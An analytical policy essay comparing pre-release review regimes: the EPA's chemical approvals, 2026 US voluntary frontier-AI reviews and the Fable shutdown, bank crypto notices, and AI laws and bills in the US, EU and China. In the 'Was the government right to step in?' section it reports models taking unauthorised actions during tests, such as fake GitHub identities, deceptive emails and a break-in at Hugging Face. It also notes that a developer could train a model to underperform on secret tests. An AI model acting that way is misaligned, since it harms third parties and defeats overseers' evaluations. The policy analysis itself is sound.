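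Suppose a company notifies the EPA of a new solvent on 2 March. Under the old law, it could start production on 31 May if the EPA had neither acted nor extended the period. Under the new law, 31 May is only the EPA's deadline for deciding. If the EPA misses it, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait for a decision before starting production.

Before the reform, the EPA made formal risk findings on about 20% of new chemicals. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let them go to market. A dropped chemical may still have been screened, because staff could look at a file, see no reason for concern and move on. Since June 2016, Congress has required the agency to make a written finding on every new chemical, including those it allows onto the market.

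The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in February 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for new chemicals since the reform. GAO also found gaps in the workforce the EPA needed to do this work.

By mid-2026 the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review, according to the American Chemistry Council. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The council represents chemical manufacturers and has an interest in making the delays look bad, but its figures fit GAO's earlier findings. GAO counted 192 new notices in fiscal 2024, so the backlog equals more than two years of filings at that rate.

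Companies may have responded by filing fewer notices. GAO counted 2,623 between June 2016 and November 2024, or just over 300 a year, compared with 192 in fiscal 2024. Companies can also request an exemption, for example for chemicals made in small amounts, and the EPA is supposed to decide on these requests within 30 days. There were 242 requests in fiscal 2024, compared with an average of about 300. Manufacturers giving up on some products or introducing them abroad could explain both declines, but so could a weak market for new chemicals.

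Congress changed the standard of review at the same time as the default on silence, and required findings on thousands of chemicals that staff could previously have dropped, so the new default doesn't explain the whole delay. With more staff, the EPA might have coped with all of this, and a serious shortage would have caused trouble even under the old law. But since 2016 a lack of staff has held up both safe and dangerous chemicals, including some that may have been less toxic than the products they would have replaced.

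The backlog figures also don't measure the benefits of the extra reviews. Nobody has a good count of the illnesses those reviews prevented, and harm from a chemical can take decades to appear. Supporters of the reform can fairly say that critics count the delays but overlook benefits that are hard to see. Their case would be stronger if Congress had kept a quick route for simple files, in which a named official signs a short finding of low concern after an initial screening. The EPA would still have had to make a decision on every chemical, but it could have spent its time on the ones that needed closer review.

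## The US pre-release review of frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026, no federal law required AI companies to get permission before releasing a model. But critics call the Trump administration's voluntary reviews de facto approval, a term for procedures that legally involve only notice or voluntary review, but in which firms don't proceed without a sign of consent.

### An order for voluntary reviews

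In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which companies could use to repair their systems and hackers could use to break into them. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The White House was drafting an order at the time that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a new model.

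Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut this period to 30 days. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not qualify. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which are organisations that get it early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

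The 30 days in the order come before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Suppose Larkspur gives officials access to its model on 1 September and passes it to the partners on 1 October. The order does not determine whether the public gets the model later that month or the following spring.

The 30-day period also limits how long the government has access, and it doesn't require the developer to wait for a result. The order gives officials no power to object, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. On paper, the order is weaker than the notify-only rules for futures contracts, which at least require an exchange to file.

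*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) classes the order as soft law, which nobody can enforce, so it relies on reputation and public scrutiny. Some people in the industry called the order a sensible first try, while other commentators thought it was toothless.

### Fable and Mythos go offline

On 12 June, just after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version it presented as safer, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't enforce the rule user by user, so it shut the models off for everyone.

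The government acted on security grounds after another private company made claims about a jailbreak of Fable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. Cato adds that the government gave verbal evidence for the controls, without a report of an expert evaluation.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Fable, though less powerful than Mythos, was still unavailable that day.

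One possible explanation for this seemingly odd order of events is that officials worried more about a weaker model that anyone could use than about a stronger one available only to a few organisations they had checked. They never published such reasoning.

The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Fable returned with stricter safeguards and passed more requests to less capable models. Anthropic's customers learned that a government decision could cut off an essential supplier without warning.

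### OpenAI waits for a go-ahead

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick about the release on 24 June. Two days later, the company gave the model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name them.

OpenAI believed that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it fell below the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for releasing it in phases.

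Altman's post about the launch is better evidence of why the plan changed. According to the Center for American Progress, he called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for something else. The company also said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. OpenAI released it the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

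OpenAI could legally have refused the request, since no order applied to its model. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused. Both companies were also considering going public, which made it a bad time for a dispute with the federal government.

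### A framework that stayed secret

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, officials went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

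Outsiders know about the framework only through people who attended the meeting or heard about it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

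The government apparently wants each model in nearly finished form, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits use by the company's own staff. The limit on staff use would partly address Helen Toner's worry about risky use inside the companies, but only while the review lasts.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry US officials, though their developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American security review.

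The exclusion may not help American companies that publish weights. They avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News reported the next day that the document was finished but unpublished. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders didn't know whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

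By August, about 100 organisations had early access as trusted partners, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for joining the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies that by September were eager to get on the list and confused about how it worked. An official who controls the list can favour one bank or software company over its rivals without blocking a model.

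### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what he called self-policing, which he described as "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

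He then set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the SI Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies will alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents.

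In November the task force also urged federal agencies to encourage companies to report serious incidents by limiting the regulatory liability of those that do, initially for 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

In December the six companies accepted dates for the promises in the accord, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

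- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges cover how a company runs itself and what it reports after something has gone wrong, so none of them requires a company to get the government's consent before releasing a model.

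The reviews under the June order are a separate process and continued through the autumn. The NSA carries them out with CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

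Officials don't have to disclose individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell how long the government held each autumn model or what it asked developers to change. The evidence of de facto approval is therefore strong for June and July but weak for the months since.

### Clock, standard, silence, reasons and appeal

| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | No announced end; 19 days offline | No announced end; 13 days of limited preview |
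| Standard | A classified threshold for cyber capability | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Default on silence | The order has none, and developers may release | The models stay off | The company waits |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Verbal evidence, by Cato's account | A request, with no published findings |
| Appeal | None | Talks with officials, or a lawsuit | Talks with officials |

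The order's only time limit did not cover OpenAI's 13-day delay, because the delay came after the model had reached its first partners. De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends. Her proposal would turn the review into an objection window with a fixed maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its grounds.

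Under her proposal, each review would have to end in one of five ways:

- The developer may release the model.
- The developer may release it on conditions.
- The developer may deploy it only to a limited extent.
- The developer must wait for a set time while officials gather more evidence.
- The government restricts the model under a named legal power.

Officials would have to give written reasons in every case. The GPT-5.6 preview would have counted as a limited deployment, but OpenAI would have known the officials' reasons and could have tried to rebut them.

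Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, regards the missing standard as a major problem. Writing for FAI on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he argued that the administration itself didn't seem to know which precautions would make it comfortable with a broad release. Developers therefore can't prepare for a review and can only ask officials what they want, though the answer may change.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape review. Officials could still publish the threshold in general terms. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long stated the key length that triggers a review, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

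A published compute threshold would also have a drawback. A developer can know a model's training compute in advance, but later fine-tuning may make the model more dangerous without taking it above the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a threshold only as a first screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities.

Appeals are the weakest part of the process. The order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Export controls are binding, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging agency actions, so a company would mostly have to rely on constitutional claims. Anthropic negotiated instead and succeeded within three weeks, but it is a large company whose executives could reach a cabinet secretary. A smaller developer couldn't count on the same access.

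### Was the government right to step in?

The order cites new national security risks from advanced AI as the reason for the reviews. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect described Mythos as a cyber weapon, but he also said there was "some truth" in the claims about the model's abilities.

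Events in July gave the worry more support. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that two of the models the administration had restricted took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

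The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't have seen the same behaviour. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and traced the episode to tests of an unreleased model in May. These incidents show that the models can do harm, but they happened during testing, so delaying the public release wouldn't have prevented them.

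A staggered release has a clear benefit if the partners use the time well. A hospital network or software maker that gets a powerful model two weeks before attackers do can find and fix some of the flaws in its own systems. This is a better reason for the GPT-5.6 delay than any finding that the model was unsafe, and the government could have stated this reason publicly without revealing anything secret.

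The case for withdrawing Fable is weaker. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, examined an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. If he is right, the shutdown gave little protection, because attackers could have used those other models. The government may have had classified evidence that he never saw, but it could still have confirmed that an expert evaluation existed.

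Several critics of the process accept that the government may need to intervene. De Mooy considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Several bills would now write such powers into law.

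The centre mainly fears that officials could secretly use the current process against opponents. For example, they could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's committee.

Cato opposes approval by an agency like the FDA but considers the current process worse, because an agency acting under a statute has to publish its reasons, hear objections and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Cato also concludes from the Fable case that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation.

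The case fits that conclusion badly, because Anthropic says it had taken part in tests and still lost access to its market. If that is accurate, the incentive is worse than Cato suggests. Under a licensing law, a company that passes the review gets a document it can rely on, but Anthropic's cooperation in June 2026 gave it no protection.

Liu's description of the order as soft law is still accurate, because the order itself contains no threat. The pressure came from the export controls. Any government with a strong power in one area of law can use it to make a voluntary programme in another area hard to refuse, so a clause ruling out licences does little to keep the programme voluntary unless it also limits those other powers.

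### When banks had to give notice of crypto plans

American bank regulators had turned notices into something close to approval a few years earlier. In April 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, asked banks in a letter to notify it of any cryptocurrency business they were planning or already conducting. The Federal Reserve sent a similar letter that August.

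Neither letter told banks to wait for permission. The FDIC promised only to review what they sent and give them feedback. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had been more explicit. Since November 2021, it had expected banks to obtain a written statement that it didn't object before they started.

Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC also wrote to about two dozen banks, asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activities while it reviewed the plans. Its inspector general reported in October 2023 that the agency had set no timetable for these reviews and hadn't told the banks what would end a review.

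A bank had good reason to comply with such a request, because the same supervisors examine it regularly and a lower rating can make it harder to open branches or buy another bank. Travis Hill, who became the FDIC's acting chairman in January 2025, said that banks had faced repeated questions, months of silence and instructions to pause, and that most of them had stopped trying.

The regulators had some reason to be cautious. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and four months later Silvergate, a bank that served the crypto industry, had to wind itself down after customers withdrew their deposits. Regulators were therefore justified in refusing risky plans, but they should have explained their refusals rather than leave a bank without an answer.

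After the change of administration, the Comptroller and the FDIC withdrew their letters in March 2025 and the Federal Reserve followed in April, so banks could again start lawful crypto business without asking first. The regulators had created the requirement by letter, so they could remove it the same way without Congress changing the law, and a later administration could bring it back just as quickly. The same applies to the AI reviews, which rest on an executive order and an unpublished framework.

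The two cases differ in how long companies waited. Anthropic and OpenAI had their main restrictions lifted within three weeks, while some banks heard nothing for months. The AI companies had the attention of senior officials, and the whole industry was watching their launches. A bank's plan to let customers buy bitcoin could go unanswered in a regional office without anyone outside noticing.

The public saw the pause letters only because a research firm working for the crypto exchange Coinbase sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC released redacted copies in December 2024, about two years and nine months after sending the first one. The Act exempts properly classified records, so a similar lawsuit over the AI reviews would probably reveal less.

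## What AI laws and bills require for new and modified models

The AI laws that American states and the European Union have passed are binding, unlike the executive order behind the federal reviews, but they rely mainly on notification. China requires public AI services to complete a filing before launching, which in practice works as approval. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them would require approval before release.

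CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, which are documents that developers publish to explain how they assess and reduce their models' risks. There is much less agreement on which changes to a model should count as a new release.

### California's report at release

Under SB 53, a developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an older one, must publish a transparency report on its website either beforehand or "concurrently". The word "concurrently" makes this a notify-only rule, since the developer could post its report and release the model at the same time.

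The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Most large developers already publish a "system card" with each major model, which satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

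SB 53 gives no official the power to delay a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company publishes no report or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. A developer that honestly reports an alarming test result can still release the model, unless its own framework commits it to withhold it.

The statute defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified". New and substantially modified models need the same report, so the lack of a definition for "new" is harmless, but the lack of one for "substantially modified" matters more because smaller changes need no report. Each large developer decides for itself which changes count as substantial, since its framework must describe how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer must then follow its framework, so the state can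 penalise it for breaking its own rule but not for choosing a lax one. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs no framework and so doesn't have to write down a rule.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether developers should measure a change from the model's previous version or from the last version they reported on. Suppose Larkspur's framework counts a change as substantial if the model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points over the previous version. Three fine-tunes in a row each raise the score by six points. None requires a report, though the score has risen 18 points since the last one. A competitor with the same threshold and the same gains, but which measures from its last report, would have had to publish after the second fine-tune.

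### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill didn't require prior approval, but the state could have punished a reckless release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite dropped the ban.

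From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will have to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Like California's law, New York's does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but registration only identifies the company and does not involve reviewing each model. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

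Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, groups all three state laws as "closely related". Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The audit isn't tied to a release, however, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the company handled it.

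### The EU's early notice and report at release

The European Union's AI Act can require notice long before a model's release. Under Article 52, a company must tell the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The notice is due "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will.

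Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they usually know early that a model will pass the threshold. If Larkspur commits on 2 February to a run that will pass it in April, it must notify the Commission by 16 February, even if it doesn't plan to release the model until June. Larkspur can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument, but the release doesn't depend on the Commission's decision. The notice gives officials several months to prepare before the release.

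Companies provide the main evidence later, in a Safety and Security Model Report. The Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for this report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. In the report, a company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. It must send the report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, when customers may already have had the model for three weeks.

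The Code is more specific than California about changes. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety has been materially weakened. Examples include training the model further, giving it new tools, and letting it use more computing power when it answers. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the update. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

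Under these rules, a company must finish its own assessment before going ahead with a risky change, but it doesn't have to wait for the Commission to finish reading that assessment. The original developer also doesn't need to give a new two-week notice for a fine-tune, because the Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model may become a provider itself, and the guidelines use one third of the original training compute as a guide to when this happens.

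### Why the Commission's veto is not approval

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and tell a company to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, unless the matter is urgent.

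Even though the regulator has such powers, Larkspur does not need its permission to release a model. Larkspur can release the model on the day it sends the report and keep selling it even if nobody at the AI Office reads the report.

The EU's procedure is therefore notify-only with a suspension power. It resembles the SEC's treatment of exchange fees, except that the SEC has only 60 days to suspend a fee, while the Commission can act against a model at any time. The company also doesn't gain the kind of protection that American telephone companies get when their regulator stays silent.

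Under this arrangement, an order may come too late, especially if the model's weights are already public. Cautious companies might avoid a dispute with the AI Office by showing it a draft report and waiting for its reaction, as merging companies already do with the European Commission. If this became routine, the EU could gradually move towards de facto prior approval without amending the Act.

### China's filing before public launch

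Chinese law calls its procedure *bei'an* (filing), which normally means putting something on record, and uses a different word for a licence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials apply this phrase broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public doesn't have to file.

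In China, a chatbot normally opens to the general public only after it has cleared a filing process for generative AI run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which examines the file and tests the service before the national office considers it. This process is separate from the algorithm filing, which on its own would be a notify-only rule. Under rules from 2022, a company can submit the algorithm filing up to ten working days after its service starts, and officials have 30 working days to record a complete file. Older rules on security assessments also require a report before a new service goes online.

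Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, when the first group of services completed their filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 completed filings.

For a first public launch in China, the filing works as prior approval: if officials don't respond, the service stays closed. Calling it a filing rather than a licence mainly weakens the company's position. China's general law on licences sets deadlines for officials and makes them give reasons for a refusal, whereas a company waiting on a filing has less to rely on if it wants to contest the delay.

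China's technical standard for generative AI also sets pass marks for these services. A model should decline at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others also concern what users might read. Officials can check a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden subjects far more easily than they can measure whether it would help someone build a weapon. The Chinese system shows that a government can run approval for hundreds of AI services, but it is weak evidence that approval would catch the most dangerous models.

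Changes fall under several rules:

- If the details in the algorithm filing change, the company must update them within ten working days.
- If new technology or functions greatly alter the service's capacity to influence or mobilise the public, the company needs another security assessment, with a report before the change goes online.
- After an "important" update to the model, the technical standard expects the company to repeat its own safety assessment.

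None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for model changes. A minor fine-tune may need only an internal check, but if a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, the old filing may not cover the new model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would extend California's rule nationwide, requiring every frontier developer to publish a report "before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model" but not to get prior approval.

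The July bill adds duties as developers grow. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and register. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government would license the IVOs but not the models.

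An IVO couldn't stop a release itself, but if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that no human supervised.

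According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, these orders could be provisional or final. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If the Secretary issued one directly after the other, a model could be off the market for 135 days before the government had to justify a renewal. Each order would state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at an expedited hearing. The developer could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

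Anthropic had almost none of these protections when it lost Fable and Mythos in June. The July bill would also make such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still get around this limit by using export controls and describing its concern as ordinary national security.

State laws were another point of dispute. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. A draft of that package would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin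 and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan but hadn't formally joined the revised bill.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full discussion draft followed on 2 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

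The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The testing would cover risky internal use, which a requirement to notify regulators only at release would miss.

The SAFE AI Act is closest to an objection procedure because it includes a power to block a release. Its exact classification depends on what happens if the evaluators have finished and the Secretary hasn't responded. If the developer may then release the model, the government has an objection window whose length depends on the testing. If the developer must wait for confirmation that the model meets the standards, the same tests amount to prior approval. Lawmakers should state which rule applies in a single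 explicit sentence, because the evaluators would work inside the company and few developers would want to release a model before their tests were finished.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing, and like both House bills, it would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

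Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI waited for a sign of consent, better than the text of Executive Order 14409. They rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills, even though only the MONITOR Act requires approval. The ranking makes sense because an approval requirement is only as demanding as the tests a model must pass. A strict standard with government testers on site could stop more of the dangerous models than a licence granted after a light outside check.

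The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. Its emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would not start until 18 months after the Act passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, after developers had replaced today's models several times.

None of the three bills is likely to pass in its present form soon, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it. Other senators have plans too. The draft under negotiation in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models, as Stan reported. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

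### What counts as a modified model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would define "substantial modification", a term California left undefined. The definition is "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights, and adding a feature.

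This definition is partly circular, because a company must report a change if it requires a risk assessment, but the company needs some assessment to find that out. The bill would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write more precise criteria, and large developers would describe in their frameworks how they make this decision.

The definition also focuses more on how a company offers a model than on how it trains one. Suppose Larkspur fine-tunes its model to be much better at breaking into computers, then offers it through the same website with the same features. The model is now more dangerous, but it isn't clear that the company has changed how it deploys it. Elsewhere the bill counts "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" towards the compute threshold, which suggests that its drafters regarded further training as a modification. The under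 secretary could try to resolve the conflict, but a developer could challenge any criteria that went beyond the statutory definition. Congress could avoid the problem by adding significant changes in capabilities to the definition.

The EU's Code handles this fine-tune better because its examples include further training and its test is whether the company's safety argument still holds. It would also apply if Larkspur left the weights alone but gave the model a tool for running programs on customers' computers. The FRONTIER Act would probably treat that tool as a new feature. California's treatment of both changes would depend on Larkspur's framework.

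The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not for general-purpose models. The term means a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company can therefore avoid a new assessment by describing a change in advance. This works for a hiring tool with one purpose, but not for a frontier model, because it has no single purpose to compare a change against.

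The SAFE AI Act could cover gradual change in another way, by letting the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. Such a limit would apply to Larkspur's three six-point improvements taken together, even if no single fine-tune counted as a new model.

The definition would matter far more under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval, than under any of the notice laws. A Californian developer that wrongly treats a change as minor publishes a report late and may pay a fine, whereas under an approval rule it would have released an unapproved model. Developers would therefore have good reason to seek approval for doubtful cases, which would add to the regulator's queue, or to bundle many small improvements into one yearly release.

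| Law or bill | What triggers the duty | Procedure | Modified models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Notify-only | Same report; "substantially modified" undefined | None; fines only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Notify-only, plus registration of large developers | Same report; term undefined | None; fines only |
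| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Similar to California | Notify-only, plus annual audits from 2028 | Follows the Californian approach | No approval needed for release |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Passing 10^25 operations; placing the model on the market | Notify-only with suspension power | Updated report if a change materially weakens the safety argument | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
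| China's generative AI filing | Launching a public service that can influence opinion | Prior approval in practice | Updated filing or new assessment, depending on the change | Officials can keep a service closed or suspend it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Notify-only with suspension power | Same report; definition focuses on deployment | Orders of 45 and 90 days for imminent catastrophic risk |
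| SAFE AI Act draft | Deploying a model publicly or internally | Testing with a power to object | Limits on capability growth could cover updates | Commerce Secretary can block release; emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Prior approval | Depends on which changes count as a new release | Refusal of approval |

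## How regulators sort changes to products already on the market

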